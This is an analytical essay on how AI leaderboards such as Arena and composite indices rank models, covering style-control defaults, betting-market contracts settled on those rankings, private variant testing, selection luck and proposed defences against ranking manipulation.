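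The Intelligence Index uses a weighted mean, so a large gain on one test raises the total in proportion to that test's weight. Keeping some tests private helps guard against inflated scores, but public tests still carry 40% of the weight. One public test, Terminal-Bench-Science, counts for 15%. A model that gained 10 percentage points on it through leaked tasks would add 1.5 points to its total, which would have been enough to put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Opus 5.5 in October.

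### Don't the best models win anyway?

Different ways of combining test results often produce the same winner. If one model beats another on every test, it finishes ahead under any weighted mean, and also under the median, mean win rate and pairwise majority. Large gaps are also hard to reverse by changing weights. Under version 5 of the index, Claude Haiku 5.5 was 22 points behind Opus 5.5. If an operator moved a third of the total weight from one group of tests to another, Haiku would draw level only if its score relative to Opus were 66 points higher in the second group than in the first. No reasonable set of weights is likely to close the gap, so a reader can trust the index to separate strong models from much weaker ones.

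The reply fails when the leaders are close and good at different things, as they usually are. Even a clear winner under one rule can lose under another. Gordienko and colleagues found that each of their suites had a model that beat every rival on more tests than it lost. B does the same in the first table of this section but loses to A on the mean score.

Vote-based rankings can be just as sensitive. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing five votes, or reversing three, was enough to change the model in first place. They chose those votes for maximum effect, and random changes barely moved the ranking. Other datasets were more stable. In one with only 3,355 comparisons, they had to remove 92 to change the winner. Across datasets, it took about 13 times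 as many changes to push one model past another by more than the margin of error. They also found that removing one influential model, with all its battles, could reorder many of the others. This resembles the effect of C and D on mean win rate, although the Bradley-Terry formula is quite different.

Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first depended on the index and the date. Fable led by five points on the Intelligence Index on 3 September, but the two were tied four days later. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led a composite index from the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points to Fable's 164. On Epoch's software-engineering index, Fable led by 167 to 164. For someone choosing between the two models for programming, that index would have been more useful than either overall ranking.

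## How does the default view become the ranking others cite?

People who repeat a leaderboard result usually leave out its settings, but a betting exchange has to state them because they determine who gets paid. Betting contracts are therefore the clearest record of which list people mean by "the best AI model". Contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, have mostly used a list other than the one Arena shows by default.

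On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For 31 January 2026, it ran two questions about Arena's text ranking. The first, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, asked which company would have the highest score "with the style control off". The second, in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?*, used the list "set to default (style control on)". Google won both, but traders cared far more about the first.

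| Settlement date | Style control | Sum traded | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | On | $302,000 | Google |
| 31 December 2025 | On | $2.4 million | Google |
| 31 January 2026 | On | $1.1 million | Google |
| 31 January 2026 | Off | $29.0 million | Google |

Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* and *Which company has top AI model end of December?* are the sources for the first two rows. About 96% of the January trading was on a ranking that Arena visitors would have seen only after changing a setting.

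That figure somewhat overstates the gap, because just over half of the $29.0 million was traded on whether Meituan or Mistral would come first, and neither had much chance. Trading on Google, the winner, came to $1.7 million in one contract and $169,000 in the other, still a ratio of ten to one.

The titles may have steered people. The unadjusted question was about the "best AI model", while the adjusted one was about the "top AI model" and had "(Style Control On)" after it. Polymarket in effect had its own default, the opposite of Arena's. By April 2026 it was also labelling some unadjusted questions, such as the one in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, which has "(Style Control Off)" in its title. Polymarket Explorer, which tracks the exchange's trades, has the matching question with style control on.

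Polymarket may have kept the unadjusted list so that each month's question would match the last. Arena's new default did not change what most of these traders were betting on.

### What a contract has to specify

Polymarket's terms have grown more detailed as Arena has added settings and columns. In August 2025 they named only the "Arena Score", the text list and style control off. The question in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* (2026) went by the "Rank" column instead, and used the score only to break ties. By August 2026, according to Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August*, the terms specified the overall text category, the "Rank" column, style control off, "Adjustments: None" and a filter set to "Models". The terms probably had to mention adjustments once Arena introduced its factuality setting in July, because turning style control off no longer identified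 a single list.

Polymarket's contracts also needed wording to cover ties. Early ones broke a tied score by the alphabetical order of company names, so Google would beat xAI. Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder tied in November 2026, for example. Under the terms in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the exchange compares unrounded scores first and uses alphabetical order only if those are also equal.

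Kalshi, a US exchange that offers similar bets, bases its rules on a different column. Its *TOPMODEL* contract pays on the model ranked first by "Rank (UB)", or upper bound, the old Arena rank that several models could share. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. *TOPAI*, Kalshi's contract on companies, is stricter and doesn't count a tie for first place as a win.

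These rules can give different results on the same list. In mid-October 2025, four models tied for first on Arena's default text list. If a contract with TOPMODEL's rules had used that list, it would have paid out on Google's model, which had the highest score. One with TOPAI's rules would have paid nobody for that day.

Neither set of Kalshi rules names a style setting. The setting appears in listings on Robinhood, a brokerage app that offers contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, from August 2026, has the same tie-breaks as TOPMODEL and gives its source as "LM Arena Leaderboard (Remove Style Controls)". It tells traders to check the "Remove Style Control" toggle when they look up the result. Robinhood evidently expected that traders might otherwise read the default list, even with money at stake.

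The same listing bars people from trading if they work for the ranking organisation or hold important non-public information about the result. That restriction matters on Arena because developers can learn how an unreleased model is doing before the public does.

A contract can also keep referring to a column after the leaderboard has replaced it. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* covered a bet in which a tie under "Rank (UB)" would make every contract lose. Arena replaced that column with tie-free ranks on 14 November, almost seven weeks before the bet settled. Anyone who then read the new rank column would have found a sole winner, even if the old rule still produced a tie. The weekly listing of August 2026 still referred to "Rank (UB)".

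Some bets depend on the scale itself, such as Robinhood's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, which concerned a score of 1,500 on the unadjusted list before 2026. Only differences between Arena scores are meaningful, so whether any model reached 1,500 depended partly on how good it was and partly on where Arena had fixed the scale.

For comparison, Kalshi also has a contract on LiveBench, a benchmark site that regularly rewrites its questions so models can't memorise the answers. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) that the bet is on which company will lead the "Coding Average" column at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Anyone who repeats those terms describes the ranking fairly fully. In August, Claude Fable 5 led that column with 85.99 points, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

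Even that market covers only nine companies, and if any other company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. An eight-member forecasting panel put the chance of that at 9.5%. The panel also gave Anthropic only a 35% chance of winning, while traders were offering close to 60 cents for its contract, so the market price did not reflect a consensus even on a narrowly defined question.

### From a rank to "capability"

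The titles of these contracts are much broader than their terms. In November 2024, Kalshi filed its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for a new contract on the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and Google models. The contract, which Kalshi categorized as "Political Decision", paid out based on the gap between the two companies' highest overall Arena scores. Its terms don't mention style control, which was already available as an option and can widen, shrink or reverse such a gap.

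Kalshi used the ranking as a measure of national competition in an earlier filing. In May 2024 it notified the regulator of a contract on whether a Chinese company would have a model ranked above Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Kalshi said that China's progress in AI relative to America's was a matter of political and public interest. The contract used Arena's "rankings (not Elo score)".

That filing predates style control, but the setting could matter to such a bet, since it moved a DeepSeek model down three places in June 2025. Someone arguing that China was or wasn't catching up could have accurately cited whichever view suited them.

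Both documents are in a federal agency's records, but they contain Kalshi's own certification, not the regulator's judgement. They show that the exchange considered Arena's ranking reliable enough to settle bets in a regulated market, but they don't show that officials relied on it.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the model took first place on Arena's default text list. The following week CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in its newsletter that GPT-5 had taken the top spot on LMArena "across all categories". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* reported that the model held first place on "LMArena's text leaderboard". Neither newsletter mentioned style control.

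Polymarket's main question for that month was to be settled using the other list. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the deciding factor was the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 August, "with the style control off". Traders put $7.5 million into the question and left 3,467 comments, compared with 37 on September's question, which used adjusted scores.

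Google probably still led the unadjusted list when GPT-5 arrived. Based on LMArena's unadjusted scores for April to July 2025, GPT-5 would have had to beat the best earlier model from outside Google by more than 31 points to overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scale AI's separate ranking supports this but doesn't prove it. GPT-5 Chat overtook Gemini there only after the style adjustment, but Scale had different voters and tested a different version of GPT-5.

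If Google did still lead, both companies could truthfully claim first place on Arena that week. A trader who bet on OpenAI because of either newsletter would have relied on a different list from the one that decided the bet.

OpenAI's lead on the default list was also brief. Google won Polymarket's adjusted question for 30 September, so a Google model had the highest score on that list less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release. By then, an undated claim that GPT-5 was first on Arena would have been out of date under either setting.

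Both newsletters were careful in other ways. CSET called the early results "a mixed bag" and noted that GPT-5 led by only a few percentage points on most tests. It also cited Artificial Analysis's composite index, where GPT-5 was first too. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that xAI's Grok 4 was ahead on two tests of pattern recognition. But neither newsletter told readers that Arena published a second ranking, which might have a different leader.

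Other evidence supports the broader claim that OpenAI had moved ahead. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks the model first of the 136 Epoch was tracking at release, with 150 points on its composite index against 147 for xAI's July model and 145 for Google's June model. The style setting affected only the claim about Arena.

### What gets lost when people repeat a ranking

To find the same ranking, a reader needs to know the leaderboard, category, adjustment and date. These examples vary in how many of those details they include.

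| Source | Claim | Category | Adjustment | Date of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, August 2025 | GPT-5 first on LMArena | "All categories" | Not given | Not given |
| Center for AI Safety, August 2025 | GPT-5 first on LMArena | Text | Not given | Not given |
| Evans, August 2025 | OpenAI at the top of "the benchmarks" | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 商傳媒, August 2026 | Bets on LiveBench's leader | Coding average | None needed | 31 December 2026, 10 a.m. |
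| 商傳媒, October 2026 | Google favourite for "best AI model" | Not given | Not given | 31 October 2026 |

The third row is from the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that GPT-5 "puts OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks". Evans was summarising a week's news in a few lines, and the statement was broadly right. But he didn't name any benchmarks, so readers could check it only by guessing which ones he meant.

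Developers also leave out details. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it stated which version had earned its LMArena score, though not prominently, and omitted the category and style setting. Without these details, a score is even harder to interpret than a rank, because the same model has different scores on the adjusted and unadjusted lists.

The claim in the last row is far removed from the votes behind it. On 13 October 2026, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best AI model, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. The article presented these odds as a reflection of the companies' strength in AI development and didn't mention Arena or any leaderboard setting.

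If the October contract had the same terms as August's, the 70% was the chance that a Google model would lead one unadjusted ranking based on votes on everyday chat. In that case, OpenAI's odds of under 1% had little to do with its technical strength. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Google's best model on its own, much harder set of tasks. Yet a reader of the article could easily have concluded that OpenAI was no longer competitive.

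Arena published an optional view, Polymarket used it to settle a question about the "best AI model", and a journalist reported the odds under that name. None of them had to say anything false. Each step fairly summarized the one before, except that it left out a condition the next reader would have needed.

Arena's branding makes this more likely. In November 2026 its home page was titled "Arena AI: The Official AI Ranking & LLM Leaderboard", and the site supplies the same title for link previews on social media. No public body has made the ranking official. Someone who sees only a shared link to the home page won't see the text list's narrower question about everyday chat.

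When a ranking is cited, its date matters at least as much as its settings. GPT-5 ranked first on Epoch AI's index at its release but has since fallen to a tie for 71st among 242 models. Someone reading an old newsletter may need the date of the ranking more than its style control setting.

### Do people act on the ranking?

People often keep a preselected option even when changing it is easy, as many employees do with the standard fund in a workplace pension. Common explanations are that switching takes effort, that the default looks like a recommendation, and that some people never notice they have a choice. All three could apply to a leaderboard, but the last is probably the most important, because a visitor who doesn't know that Arena has an unadjusted list won't look for it.

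But findings about pensions don't transfer directly to leaderboards, because an employee who does nothing ends up in the default fund. Looking at a ranking doesn't select a model, so the ranking affects what people use only if they, or someone they listen to, act on it.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight people in computer science: five PhD students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on language processing, two on how people interact with computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered how each person had last chosen a model and whether a ranking had ever influenced a decision.

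Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one put the share at 90%. Seven also tested models themselves. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One participant who did use them described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a rough first guess that helped shorten the list of candidates.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted the rankings but used them anyway, which is the paradox in their title. Their counts support a weaker claim, since they recorded this attitude in six people and only three described using leaderboards to narrow their options. The participants who barely knew that leaderboards existed also probably weren't relying on them.

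All eight interviewees preferred vote-based rankings to fixed benchmarks. One found votes more reliable because they come from real users' prompts, and another couldn't tell what a benchmark score of 68% or 72% meant. But the interviewers had shown everyone examples of both kinds, so some people may have formed their preference during the interview. If the preference is real, Arena's default matters more, because these readers would turn to a list like Arena's first.

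The sample of eight researchers is far too small to estimate how common any of this is. Even if it had been random, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 24% to 91%. It wasn't random, because Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one Canadian university and participants' contacts. One researcher conducted and coded all the interviews. Companies that buy AI models may also behave quite differently from students who use the free version.

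Because recommendations matter, the ranking's influence is also hard to trace. A student who follows a colleague's advice may never look at Arena, but the colleague may have seen a post about the new number one. Asking people why they chose a model would miss that effect. The colleague may instead have tried the model and liked it, in which case the ranking did not affect the choice.

The interviews suggest that pressure from reviewers can make researchers take account of the top of a ranking even if they don't trust it. All three language researchers said that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the best current models. One called this "a tradition". Another had faced questions about not using a larger model, although the university couldn't afford the computing power. The researchers in the other fields felt no such pressure.

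Betting odds can't show whether a higher rank brings in customers or raises a company's share price. The price of a contract on Arena's leader follows the ranking because the ranking decides the payout, but a company's sales depend on many other things. A new model usually arrives with a new price, new features and a lot of publicity, and any of these could explain a jump in use after it reaches first place.

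The best test of whether a ranking influences which model customers choose would use a day when the ranking changed but the models did not. Artificial Analysis came close to this on 27 October 2026, when version 5 of its index moved Gemini 4 Argon well behind GPT-6 Astra. If customers had then switched from Argon to Astra, the new ranking would have been a plausible cause. But the next day Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon first, which gave Argon's customers another reason to leave.

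Arena's switch to the adjusted list in 2025 would have been an even better case, because it reordered several well-known models using the same votes. To study it, a researcher would need usage figures for each model and the exact date of the switch, which is still unknown.

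## How do AI developers respond to the ranking?

AI developers clearly follow Arena's ranking, whether or not customers do. In early 2025 several developers tested unreleased models on the site under code names, and Meta appears to have tested 27 shortly before it launched Llama 4. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were now judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

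Most of what outsiders know about this private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which first appeared in April 2025. The paper uses data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private models from the data it releases, so the researchers also collected battles from the live site for about three months.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came from researchers with a stake in the result. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere and a ninth for the Allen Institute for AI, and both organizations have models on Arena. The authors disclosed Cohere's submissions and explained that they began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. LMArena, which had its own reputation to defend, answered with a list of corrections, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion'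 Writeup*. Only some of its objections hold up well.

### Who was testing in private?

The researchers asked each unnamed model who had made it, and attributed it to a company if its answers consistently named that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka on the main site between January and March 2025. Meta had 16 more on the vision leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic labs. This method can misidentify a model, because models don't always answer consistently, but LMArena did not dispute Meta's total in its reply.

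The researchers suspect that the practice was older. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model retook first place a day later. Nobody develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been working on both at once. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a company with two finished models could have timed the releases this way without choosing either model by its Arena score.

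LMArena correctly objected to the claim that private testing was an "unstated policy", since it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which the published rules evidently hadn't made clear.

LMArena also objected that nobody got special treatment, since any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as Arena had the capacity. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers counted only four from Cohere, all submitted for their study, but their count covers the main site and LMArena's includes vision models. The nine tests are good evidence that Arena helped developers who asked, but they don't show that every developer knew it could ask. Cohere's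 researchers say they learned of the practice only when they talked to Arena's staff in late 2024.

LMArena also stressed that it listed only publicly available models, though it had not followed that rule with Meta's experimental Maverick. When LMArena does follow the rule, it leaves unreleased models off the leaderboard, so a developer can test 27 variants and release one without the public ever seeing the other 26 scores.

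### How much of a winner's score is luck?

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true strength plus a random error, and the developer releases the variant that happened to score highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

expected best score = true strength + c × s

Here s is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in one score. The multiplier c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 27 variants, c is about 2.0, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models should score about two standard errors above its true level.

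After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6.3 Arena points. The table shows how much this chance error inflates the winner's score, and how much of the inflation remains after the winner receives more votes.

| Equal variants tested | c | Luck after 3,000 votes each | After 3,000 fresh votes | After 27,000 fresh votes |
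|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 5 points | 1.0 point |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 6 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 7 points | 1.4 points |

LMArena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. But the gain depends on the number of votes, and with only 1,000 per variant, the best of 27 would gain about 22 points from luck.

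The first version of the paper had a much larger figure, which LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes as a 100-point gain from 20 variants. LMArena objects that the researchers simply drew scores from a bell curve whose width they chose. A wider curve produces a bigger gain regardless of what happens on Arena.

The criticism was fair, and the researchers changed the simulation. In their May 2025 revision, they generated battles, calculated Bradley-Terry scores from them and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. A summary box in the same version still gives about 100 points for ten variants. Even a 50-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the standard error after 3,000 votes. Unless each simulated variant had very few votes, most of that gain must come from real differences between the variants.

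The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes the margins of error that LMArena had complained were missing from one experiment. The abstract for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI and refers only to "one provider" with 27 variants. Singh, Nan and colleagues still name several companies in their conference slides on how often Arena showed each one's models.

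### What fresh votes can't remove

Votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant have no tendency to favour it by luck. If Arena pools them with the earlier votes, the remaining luck is

remaining luck = initial luck × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

LMArena was therefore right that this bias shrinks towards zero, but whether it does so "quickly" depends on how many fresh votes arrive. In its reply, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models had been in testing at once. Suppose a developer picked the best of 27 equally good variants after 2,000 votes each. The winner's score would start about 16 points too high by luck and would still be about 8 points too high when LMArena removed the label. That remaining error is larger than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on the text list in November 2026.

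Arena could remove the problem completely by discarding the votes from private testing and starting again at release. A developer would then gain nothing from lucky private results, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

When the variants really differ, only part of the top scorer's lead is luck. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 6.3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 11.8, and the top scorer should land about 24 points above the average variant. Roughly 17 of those points are real and 7 are luck. Fresh votes remove the 7 points of luck, but the other 17 remain because Arena's voters really do prefer that variant.

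LMArena considers this a benefit. It argues in a technical note that helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job", and The Decoder quotes it as saying that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people. That is reasonable if the model's users want roughly what Arena's voters want. For a company whose customers want short, accurate answers to questions about contracts, the variant with the highest Arena score may be the wrong one to release. The benefit also disappears if the developer lists one variant and releases another, as Meta did with Maverick.

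The researchers also tried selection on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points. But a developer who picks the best result benefits from this noise, so the reply doesn't refute the researchers' argument.

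They then tested two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so part of it is probably real. Nine models ranked between the two.

### Luck without private testing

A developer can also raise its chance of finishing first by publicly listing several near-copies of a model. If ten developers each list one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one of them lists three near-copies instead, it holds three of the 12 entries and its chance rises to 25%.

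Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where the average pair of models had been compared 30 times or fewer. They were also larger for models ranked just below several others with similar scores, since a few extra points can lift a model past all of them.

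Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer had ranked above it. If a developer submits two copies of a model, P and Q, and ranks P first, Q can never score higher than P. The developer's best score is therefore always P's, and the second copy gives it no extra chance at a lucky high score. The rule works less well when a developer doesn't know which of its models is better or has a reason to misreport the order. A developer might put a downloadable model first to protect its chance of leading the list of downloadable models.

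Benchmarks have the same problem even when every developer enters one model, because the top score goes to whichever strong model was luckiest with the questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly re-ranking the models on random samples of the tasks. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

One of those benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, but Xu and colleagues estimate the models' true level at 78.3% and attribute the other 0.9 points to luck. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions secret doesn't reduce this luck, because it comes from the limited number of questions.

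### Who gets the votes and prompts?

Every battle also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees all the prompts the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%. Cohere had about 206,000 samples, more than xAI's 151,000 but far fewer than OpenAI's 1.24 million.

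LMArena disputed the researchers' figure for the share of open models, saying they had put it at 8.8% when its own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from how "open" is defined. The revised paper gives 8.9% for 41 models with fully open-source licences and 29.7% for 83 other models with downloadable weights. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Proprietary models received the remaining 61.4% of the data. If these were the other 119 of the 243 models, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one. The disparity is real but smaller than it appears from the company totals, because OpenAI and Google also had many models on the site.

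Some developers collect more prompts than others partly because Arena shows their models more often. One OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled on their busiest days, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual gap. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. That policy is sensible for a free chat site, but it gives the most prompts to developers who are already ahead.

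Private testing can also increase the share of prompts a developer collects. When Cohere's researchers had three variants on the site instead of one, their share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Does Arena data help a model win?

The researchers tested whether this data is useful for training. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena: 0%, 30% or 70%. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

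| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112%, while the score on general exam questions fell slightly. The researchers conclude that training on Arena data makes a model better at Arena-like prompts but not better in general.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate a 112% gain on Arena. That is correct, but the revised paper's abstract claims the gain only for ArenaHard. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. This makes some gain on Arena plausible but doesn't show its size, because a test can rank existing models correctly and still overrate one trained on similar prompts. The researchers also did not measure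 how much of the gain came from better content and how much from a style that appeals to AI judges.

Recent Arena data is also likely to help because users repeat prompts. In a sample of 197,217 one-question conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the total by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, which should have reduced this advantage.

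It is not known whether large developers train on their Arena prompts. The researchers think it likely, given how much a high rank is worth, but offer no direct evidence. They also point out that a company could use the prompts less directly, for example to decide how much coding or mathematics to put in its training data.

### Models that Arena retired

Arena stops showing older models so that new ones can collect votes. Its code listed 47 models as retired, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, mostly without notice to their developers. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models. LMArena did not dispute these counts in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

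Retiring models can distort scores because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each model's strength stays the same across its battles. But Arena's prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, for example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English.

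Other models' scores can shift as well. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another, and the prompts gradually shifted from the first kind to the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B's early wins still counted, but B was never compared with D on the tasks where D was stronger, so B ranked higher than it should have and D ranked lower.

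In a second simulation, with seven models, only certain pairs could battle. The ranking put four of them in the wrong place because too few battles connected the groups of models.

Both simulations show that the problem is possible, but they are much smaller than Arena, where hundreds of models share many opponents. The researchers didn't measure how many real models had the wrong rank. The newest models, which compete for first place, are probably the least affected because they are compared with one another on current prompts.

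### What a default makes worth optimising

The default matters to developers because it can change which improvement raises a model's score most. Suppose a company can make only one of two changes before a launch. Better training on facts would add 5 Arena points, and longer answers would raise average length by a quarter of a standard deviation. If LMSYS's 2024 length coefficient still held, the longer answers would add about 11 points on an unadjusted list and almost none on an adjusted one. The company should therefore choose longer answers if it is aiming for the top of the unadjusted list, and better training on facts if it is aiming for the top of the adjusted one.

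An adjusted default weakens the incentive to pad answers but doesn't remove it. Polymarket's largest contracts have paid out based on the unadjusted list, so companies have a reason to care about both rankings.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse such incentives as a game. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding, mathematics and writing, and tries to maximise

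payoff = Σₖ wₖ × (chance of beating rivals at skill k) − cost of investment

The evaluator sets the weights wₖ. If it raises the weight on coding, developers gain more from improving their models' coding, all else being equal. In this formula, switching on style control is like reducing the weight on length and formatting.

The paper then looks at real Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. When a developer released a new model, the model tended to improve most in the categories where the developer had been furthest behind. For every extra 10 points the developer trailed the leading rival in a category, its new model gained about 4.8 points more there. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

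This is what one would expect if developers used Arena to find their weak spots, but Raman and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the leaderboard caused the improvement. A company that is behind in coding has a good reason to catch up even without a leaderboard, because customers pay for coding. The study also can't show whether developers changed how their models write, because the categories cover subjects and types of request, not style.

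### Did developers change their models for the ranking?

The best evidence is still the chat version of Maverick, which gave long, decorated answers. Arena's default was probably still the unadjusted list at the time, so the case fits the incentive well. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. However, the quoted remark is about benchmarks in general and doesn't mention Arena or answer style.

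According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI contractors had worked on improving Grok 3's place on a coding leaderboard, allegedly with prompts resembling those in Arena's web-development rankings. LMArena's chief executive described such data collection as a normal part of developing a model. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the Maverick case. If it is accurate, at least one developer besides Meta paid for work aimed at a particular leaderboard.

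Long answers don't prove that a developer was chasing votes, however, because training on ordinary human preferences could also make a model wordy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave much longer answers after training with a reward model based on English speakers' choices between answers, but slightly shorter ones after training with a reward model based on multilingual choices. The researchers suspect that the English raters preferred longer answers and that training exaggerated this preference.

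Newer models still differ a good deal in style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses Compar:IA, a French site where people also vote on pairs of answers. Of the formatting features it covers, bold text had the strongest association with votes. Adjusting for style changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models by a statistically significant amount. Heavy formatters, including Mistral Large and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fell, and several more concise models rose. So a developer could still gain votes through formatting, but these figures don't show why any company's model writes as it does.

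Arena's 2025 change of default would allow a better test. If developers were responding to the default, models they trained after the switch should give shorter and plainer answers than the same companies' earlier models on the same prompts. No such study has come to light. For now, the idea that style control changed how developers train their models is only a reasonable inference from their incentives.

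### Deliberate manipulation

Private testing and training on Arena data at least help developers build a model that voters like, but people can also raise a model's rank without improving the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes to show that people could move models up a ranking through dishonest votes, one-sided choices of prompt or extra entries. The researchers did not try this on the live site, and they don't accuse any developer of having done it. A ranking with millions of votes is harder to manipulate, because the effort required grows roughly in line with the number of votes.

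They propose a different defence for each weakness. A site can counter dishonest voting by verifying users' accounts, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and stopping users from skipping large numbers of battles. It can counter one-sided prompts by grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of one kind doesn't dominate the score. It can counter extra entries by refusing to accept many similar models at once.

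Fleisig and colleagues also suggest changing the formula so that wins by strong models count for more. They first rank the models by their head-to-head results, then weight each model's wins by

weight = (1 − b) + b / r

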